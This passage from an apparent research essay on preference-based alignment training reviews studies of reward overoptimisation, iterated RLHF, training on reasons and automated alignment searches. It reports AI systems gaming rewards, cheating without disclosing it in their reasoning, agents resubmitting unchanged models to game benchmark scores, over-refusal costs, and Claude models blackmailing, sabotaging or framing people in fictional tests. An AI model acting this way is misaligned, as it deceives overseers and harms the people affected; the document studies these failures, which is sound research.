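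| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% |

The overall figures match a plain average over six evaluations, so a single test accounts for most of them. Without that test, the first run's average would be about 2.4%. Golechha and colleagues conclude that cheating appeared consistently but did not consistently spread to other behaviour. When they combined the documents with the prompts, GPT-OSS 120B learned to cheat but became significantly less misaligned overall.

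Their control runs used the same reinforcement learning with the loopholes closed, which helps to separate the effect of optimisation from that of the faulty reward. For Olmo 32B, misbehaviour was significantly higher with the loopholes open, so the amount of training can't be the whole explanation. The evidence for Olmo 7B is weaker because misbehaviour also rose slightly in its control run. The documents themselves raised misbehaviour in Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B before any reinforcement learning, which Anthropic had not found with its own model.

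Golechha and colleagues also varied the KL penalty in the version with prompts. For Olmo 7B, overall misbehaviour was 4.0% with no penalty and 4.3% with a coefficient of 0.02 (β = 50), practically no difference. Olmo 32B misbehaved less with the penalty, but it also more often cheated without mentioning it in its written reasoning. They picked each checkpoint by hand just after cheating peaked, so these runs don't compare equal amounts of training. On this evidence, a KL penalty doesn't reliably stop cheating from generalising to wider misbehaviour, and loosening it doesn't reliably increase that generalisation.

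### Many requirements in place of one score

A model can get a high average score on the training tasks whether it has learned habits that carry over or habits like Alice's. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) propose replacing the single objective with many requirements and testing the model on requirements it hasn't trained on. They call this Aligned-PAC learning, after "probably approximately correct" learning, a standard theory of how well success on a sample carries over to new examples.

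Each requirement specifies a way to measure loss, a distribution of examples, and the highest acceptable average loss. For a self-driving car, one requirement might limit how far it departs from ordinary human driving, and another might limit collisions in hazardous situations. A car that already drives normally enough gets no credit for driving even more normally, so it can't make up for collisions that way. The thresholds also remove the incentive to optimise any single proxy further once it is good enough, although a model could still reach a threshold by cheating.

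To test a finished model, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua take the amount by which each requirement's average loss exceeds its threshold, square it, and average the squares. They then estimate how much larger this average is for the whole population of requirements than for the training ones. With all losses and thresholds between 0 and 1, an error of at most 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.05, their simple estimator needs

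$$\left\lceil \frac{8\ln(4/0.05)}{0.1^2} \right\rceil = 3{,}506$$

fresh requirements with 10 examples each. It also needs the same number of random draws from the training requirements, again with 10 new examples each, for a total of 70,120 examples.

An error of 0.1 is quite large on this scale, because an average squared excess of 0.1 could mean that one requirement in ten fails as badly as possible. Reducing the error to 0.01 takes 350,563 fresh requirements with 100 examples each, or about 70 million examples including those for the training requirements. A more elaborate estimator checks most requirements briefly and a few in detail. The number of requirements it needs is still proportional to one over the squared error, but the total number of examples also grows at that rate instead of faster. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that no method improves on these rates in the worst case.

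A pass-or-fail test requires much less testing. A developer could draw 60 requirements, test each on 35 examples, and accept the model only if it meets all 60 thresholds. If the model exceeds the threshold by more than 0.1 on more than 10% of all requirements, it has at most a 5% chance of passing. But a good model may also fail, because a requirement it only just meets will often look violated in a sample of 35. With either test, developers have to finalise the model before drawing the requirements. If they use the results to improve it, they need to draw new requirements for the next test.

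These tests can detect a failure to generalise but can't prevent one. The paper also describes a training method that repeatedly gives more weight to the requirements the model is failing. The method assumes that some model can meet every requirement by some margin. That may be false when people disagree. In the earlier example, where 51% of people slightly prefer one answer and 49% strongly prefer the other, no policy gives both groups an average value of 0.55. Even when the assumption holds, with 100 requirements and an improvement of 0.1 per round, the guarantee requires about 24,000 rounds, each of which trains a model. The result is a random mixture of these models that meets the *training* requirements on average. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how many training requirements a learner needs before it will meet new ones.

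All the guarantees also depend on how the population of requirements is chosen. Thousands of near-duplicate requirements could satisfy the formulas yet omit something people care about. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI system could propose requirements and look for missing ones, but they warn that it might share the trained model's blind spots. In the experiment with 20 policies, a developer who drew every requirement from labels A, D and F, and set thresholds the trained model could comfortably meet, would certify a model that refuses every question under the other three labels.

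## Whether a different training setup removes the trade-offs

Most of the declines described so far came from similar training setups. Researchers collected comparisons once, recording which answer was preferred but not why. They then fitted a small reward model that gave each answer a single number, and increased one setting without updating the reward model. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes overoptimisation as the usual result of optimising a fixed learned reward.

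Developers can instead collect new comparisons as the model changes, reward several qualities separately, teach the model why one answer is better, and adjust the data and the training method together. If doing so makes the trade-offs disappear, they came from an older training setup and reveal little about preference-based alignment in general. The padded-answer example in the first section gives this objection some support, because a few comparisons that included the missing answer eliminated the problem.

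Each feature of the old recipe needs its own test:

- *Frozen reward model.* With the same total number of comparisons, taking some of them from the optimised model should prevent the later fall in true value.
- *Single score.* Separate targets should improve some goals without lowering others at the same optimisation strength.
- *Labels without reasons.* Two sets of examples should show the same behaviour in the same situations, and only one set should explain it. The explained set should lead to better behaviour in unlike situations, without making the model less helpful.
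- *One setting turned up.* Changing several settings together should beat the best result from changing one, on tests that played no part in choosing the settings.

### Retraining the reward model between rounds

In iterated RLHF, developers sample new pairs of answers from the model they have just optimised, collect raters' choices, fit a new reward model and optimise again. This could fix problems like the previous section's harmful answer, which raters hardly ever see until optimisation makes it common. Once raters have rejected that answer in a fresh sample and the reward model scores it correctly, optimising from the same reference policy at β = 50 produces the best answer almost every time, and average true value is 0.90 instead of 0.36.

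However, retraining corrects only the errors that optimisation has exposed. Suppose the reference policy gives a second harmful answer once in a million samples, and the reward model also scores it at 1. At β = 50 in the second round, this answer makes up only 0.15% of the output, so a small sample could easily miss it. At β = 100, it makes up 18%.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested retraining with the gold-model design. A 7-billion-parameter reward model acted as the judge, the language model had 410 million parameters, and the main proxies had 70 million. Each of the four rounds added comparisons for 1,000 instructions and then ran 6,000 steps of PPO with a very weak KL penalty (β = 10,000 in the convention used here).

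In the first round, the gold score collapsed once KL divergence passed about 200, and it ended below zero. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high KL divergence, provided each round restarted from the reference policy. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round, but most methods gained little after the third. Slight overoptimisation remained after the fourth round under every design Wolf and colleagues tried.

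The best design pooled the comparisons from all rounds. Its fourth reward model therefore learned from four times as many comparisons as its first, and more data reduces overoptimisation even without retraining. Two other designs provide a cleaner test because they kept the number of comparisons constant. One used only the newest comparisons, and the other sampled equally from every round. Both also avoided the collapse, so the source of the comparisons matters as well as their number. Training another reward model on 4,000 comparisons from the reference policy alone would have shown how much of the pooled design's advantage came from quantity.

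A better reward model couldn't always repair a language model that had already overoptimised. When each round continued from the last optimised model, the average gold score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth round. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the outputs. The exponential formula suggests the same explanation, because good answers that have become very rare need a much larger β to become common again. Starting each round partway between the previous round's starting and finishing models worked better, but it didn't repair the most overoptimised runs.

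Retraining on the judge's choices also makes the proxy reproduce the judge's errors more closely. If raters prefer agreement with a false belief in 55% of mixed pairs, four rounds will measure the same preference four times, and the reward gap will stay at 0.20. Wang and colleagues suggest that models and evaluators that adapt to each other often settle on shared blind spots. The iterated experiment can't test this, because the judge's score was its only measure of true value. It also used a single simulated judge, so it can't measure how well training represents people who disagree.

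### Training on reasons as well as behaviour

OpenAI tried two early alternatives to training on labels that come without reasons. Deliberative alignment, introduced in 2024, teaches reasoning models the text of OpenAI's safety policies and trains them to reason about the relevant policy before they answer. OpenAI reported that the trained models resisted jailbreaks better and also refused fewer harmless requests. Safe-completion training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5 in 2025, trains the model to give the most helpful answer that the safety policy allows, instead of choosing between full compliance and outright refusal. OpenAI again reported improvements in both safety and helpfulness. These results are evidence against a fixed trade-off between the two goals. But they concern how well models follow one company's policy, which is a narrow kind of value coverage.

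Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, come closer to isolating the effect of reasons. Their tests placed Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could pursue its assigned goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. On average it misbehaved in 22% of trials. They then fine-tuned it on different sets of examples:

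| Training examples | Approximate size | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar situations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of situations, with responses that discuss ethics | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | 1% |

Every example in the second row showed a model declining to misbehave in a situation very similar to the test, but training on these examples helped only slightly. Kutasov and colleagues produced the better responses by adding instructions to the prompt while generating the examples, then removed the instructions before training. The difference was probably not due to the number of examples, because results were similar when they cut each dataset to 8,000 transcripts.

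The comparison still varies more than whether the model gives reasons. The most effective instructions also asked the model to be open about its uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people. Those are values, so the better examples may have worked partly because they showed more cautious and transparent behaviour. A stricter test would compare one set of responses with a copy that has the explanations deleted and the actions unchanged.

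The advice examples provide the best evidence of generalisation because in them a user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, whereas in the tests the model must act itself, using tools. The quality of the advice was crucial. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit its constitution (Anthropic's written account of the character and values it wants Claude to have), misbehaviour was 19%. The model trained on advice also did best overall on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of misconduct.

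Training directly on situations like the test was less reliable. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such examples, and it almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training relied on the newer methods. Optimising for a narrow set of situations can hide a failure to generalise, but other training data improved both the test result and wider behaviour.

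None of these fine-tuning comparisons varies β, because they train on examples instead of optimising a reward. Another experiment, by Kutasov and colleagues, does bear on the amount of optimisation. They trained smaller models on documents about the constitution, then used reinforcement learning on tasks that reward harmlessness. The early improvement lasted, and alignment continued to improve during reinforcement learning. This was a favourable test, because the later rewards encouraged the same behaviour as the earlier training. Rewards for completing difficult tasks might not encourage that behaviour, and Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat where the environment encourages it.

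A low rate of misbehaviour also can't show what happened to helpfulness. A model that declined every unusual task would never blackmail anyone.

### Automated searches for better training methods

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) changed almost every part of the training setup at once. They had teams of Claude Opus 4.8 agents read the literature, invent training methods, test them and build on each other's results. The teams worked separately on ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. Most of the experiments trained open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and each attempt had about 30 minutes on one GPU.

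For each problem, the agents tried to raise a score, which was the geometric mean of a method's results on three to five benchmarks. Each result was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method closed. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on the third, the ordinary average is 60% but the geometric mean is zero. The agents were therefore still maximising a single number, but they could not score well if they neglected one benchmark entirely. Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the problem.

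The researchers hid one benchmark per problem from the agents, and on all ten problems the highest-scoring method beat the untrained model on that benchmark. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In simulated conversations run by Petri, an automated auditing tool, they reduced misbehaviour on almost every problem.

This success depended on a broad target. When a team optimised for only one prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. The same method closed 2.0% of the gap on a second prompt-injection benchmark and widened the gap by 11.9% on a third. Three more teams each optimised for a single jailbreak benchmark, and their best methods brought almost no average improvement on the others. Optimising for a narrow target therefore does weaken generalisation, but developers can reduce this loss by measuring more of the behaviour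 they care about.

#### Returns to further search

Choosing the best of 150 methods also optimises against the benchmarks, and some of the gains may come from luck. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance.

To see whether higher benchmark scores kept bringing better behaviour, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different parts of the ranking on two problems. Lower audit scores are better:

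| Method | Prompt injection | Deception |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 8.7 | 7.5 |
| Near the bottom of the ranking | 7.8 | 8.1 |
| Near the middle | 2.5 | 5.4 |
| Best on the benchmarks | 2.1 | 5.7 |

Audit results showed little or no further improvement from the middle of the ranking to the top, but no clear decline either. Chen and colleagues rightly leave open whether this is a plateau or slow progress, since four methods per problem are too few to tell.

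#### Side effects on instruction-following and helpfulness

An earlier version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, said that the selected methods preserve general capability. The later version says "largely preserves", and its appendix reports that scores on IFEval, a test of precise instruction-following, fell on all ten problems. On five of them, they fell by 9.5 to 12 percentage points.

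The researchers accepted these methods because their rule rejected a method only if its 95% confidence interval lay entirely below the untrained model's. With 200 test questions, this requires a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points. Two overlapping intervals can still indicate a significant difference, though. If the two intervals are about equally wide, a standard test of the difference needs a drop of only about 8 to 9 points, so the five largest drops would all count as significant. The consistent direction is telling too. If training had no effect on instruction-following, ten independent comparisons would all show a fall about once in a thousand times. (Some of the ten share a target model, so they aren't fully independent.)

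Two longer searches measured the cost to helpfulness more directly. In these, agents spent a week trying to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour together in a single model. The researchers rejected any method that made the model refuse significantly more reasonable requests, which they rated from 1 (no unjustified refusal) to 10 (refusing a plainly harmless request). For the 32-billion-parameter model, the results were:

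| | Safety score | Over-refusal rating |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0 | 1.011 |
| Best accepted method | 21.6 | 1.047 |
| Highest-scoring rejected method | 48.0 | 1.871 |

The accepted method improved all ten kinds of behaviour while hardly increasing refusals, which is evidence against a strict trade-off at the starting point. But every method that scored between 21.6 and 48.0 failed the over-refusal check. In the search on a 72-billion-parameter model, all 12 methods that outscored its own accepted method were rejected, with over-refusal among the reasons. The ten safety goals were largely compatible with each other, but all of them conflicted with willingness to help. Chen and colleagues note that a week's search doesn't establish a limit, and a better method might have gained more safety without extra refusals.

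In the most ambitious test, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the safety gap in about 60 hours with around 2,400 examples, while the released Opus 4.8 had closed 72%. The comparison favours the automated method because the agent chose its best attempt using the same kind of audit that produced the final score. Petri was therefore the optimisation target in these later experiments and no longer an independent check.

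### Which goals the tests measured

A method can look free of trade-offs because nobody measured the goal that it sacrificed. None of the three studies with detailed results measured optimisation strength, value coverage and generalisation together:

| Study | Optimisation strength | Value coverage | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf and colleagues | KL divergence throughout each run | One simulated judge | New prompts from the same dataset |
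| Kutasov and colleagues | Amount of data and training steps | One company's constitution | Situations unlike the training examples |
| Chen and colleagues | Amount of search, with β not varied separately | Ten known failures, plus refusals in the longer searches | Hidden benchmarks, audits and larger models |

The evidence is weakest on value coverage. Almost everyone wants models to avoid deception and blackmail, so success there is weak evidence of how well a model handles questions on which people disagree. Chen and colleagues tested for social bias by checking whether a person's gender or race affected what the model wrote about them. A model could pass those tests and still express only the majority's opinions. Anthropic acknowledges that the study didn't measure political bias. Earlier sections described methods that address disagreement, such as separate rewards for each group and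 training on a range of human answers, but these studies didn't combine them with retraining or explanations.

### Replies to the objection

These improvements do not rule out a trade-off, because the earlier methods may have been inside the frontier, where a model can still become both safer and more helpful. Developers might still have to choose between the two once they reach the frontier. The search on the 32-billion-parameter model fits this description well, since its safety score rose to 21.6 with almost no loss elsewhere and then rose further only with many more refusals.

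This reply cannot be tested, however, if every improvement is taken to show that the frontier was further away than anyone thought. Its defenders would have to name a combination of results that no method can reach with a given model, dataset and budget. A small ablation on sycophancy shows how much results can depend on the method. Chen and colleagues restricted one search to ordinary supervised fine-tuning with freely constructed data, and its best method closed 4.5% of the gap. When they also allowed a KL term that trains the model towards the outputs of a frozen copy of itself, the best method closed 18.7%. The unrestricted search reached 26.4%. Each figure comes from one search on one small model, without the hidden benchmark, but the first search's 4.5% was far below what other methods achieved.

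Another reply is that OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated their own models and methods. Kutasov and colleagues warn that their results may depend on Anthropic's training infrastructure and evaluations. In the automated study, Claude models proposed the methods, checked them for cheating, and acted as both auditor and judge in the simulated conversations. These models could share blind spots, as a gold model and its proxy can. The automated study is easier to check than the others because most of its experiments used open models and its code is public. Outside replication is worth the effort, since the UK AI Security Institute confirmed only part of Anthropic's original reward-hacking result when it rebuilt the experiment with open models.

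Several of the successful methods also used information that preference comparisons don't contain. For example, a constitution can state that a model should correct a false belief even if the user would prefer agreement. An outside source like this is needed when raters always favour flattery, as in the earlier example. Kutasov and colleagues found a similar problem when they selected training examples with the preference model that Anthropic used for RLHF. This worked even less well than selecting examples in which the model simply behaved well. They think the preference model was poor at recognising good behaviour in those situations.

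These methods are therefore good evidence about what alignment training can achieve, but weaker evidence about what a developer can learn from preferences alone. Iterated RLHF is the only one that still relies on preferences alone, and some overoptimisation remained when it was used.

### Tracing a failure to its cause

A serious failure in a model trained with newer methods wouldn't by itself show that the trade-offs remain. Suppose a developer's pre-release tests find that a model takes actions it wasn't authorised to take. Strong preference optimisation could be the cause, but so could training that rewarded the model for finishing tasks by any available means, safety training that left out the relevant situations, or capabilities that earlier models lacked.

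Claude 4's blackmail shows how hard it is to infer the cause from the failure. Kutasov and colleagues considered whether the safety training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour and whether other training had caused it. After experiments with different data, they concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training, the vast majority of which was ordinary chat without tool use. Lowering β wouldn't have fixed this lack of data coverage. To blame a failure on optimisation strength, a developer would need to train the same model on the same data with less optimisation and find that the failure went away.

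### An experiment that could decide

A decisive experiment would fix the base model, the prompts and a budget of, say, 40,000 comparisons. In one setup, all the comparisons would come from the reference policy and the reward model would stay frozen. In another, raters would compare the latest model's answers in four rounds of 10,000 comparisons each. The experimenters would run each setup with and without the raters' written reasons, and train each of the four resulting versions at five values of β. They should also report how many hours of rating each version used, because reasons take time to write.

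They would then need separate measures for each goal:

- *Strength:* the proxy reward and the KL divergence per answer, as well as β.
- *Value coverage:* ratings from several groups of people who supplied none of the training labels, including ratings of how well the model presents a minority view on request.
- *Generalisation:* correctness and helpfulness on new prompts, for new kinds of user and in unfamiliar situations, all chosen before training begins. Experts with enough time and access to the sources would judge correctness.

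With human ratings, the experiment would be expensive but feasible. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in approval from 50% to 45%, the experimenters would need about 1,570 ratings of each model from each group of raters. With 20 models and three groups, that comes to about 94,000 ratings, slightly fewer than the number of pairs the gold model labelled in the 2022 experiments. The experimenters should spread the ratings over several training runs of each setup, because two runs of the same setup can behave quite differently.

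If raising β beyond some point lowered value coverage or generalisation in all four setups, the changes that the objection proposes would not have removed the trade-off. If retraining or written reasons improved every measure, and no measure fell at the largest β, the objection would be right for that model and range of optimisation. The result could also be mixed. Retraining might prevent the fall in correctness but not the fall in the minority groups' ratings, because new comparisons from the same pool of raters would repeat the majority's preference.
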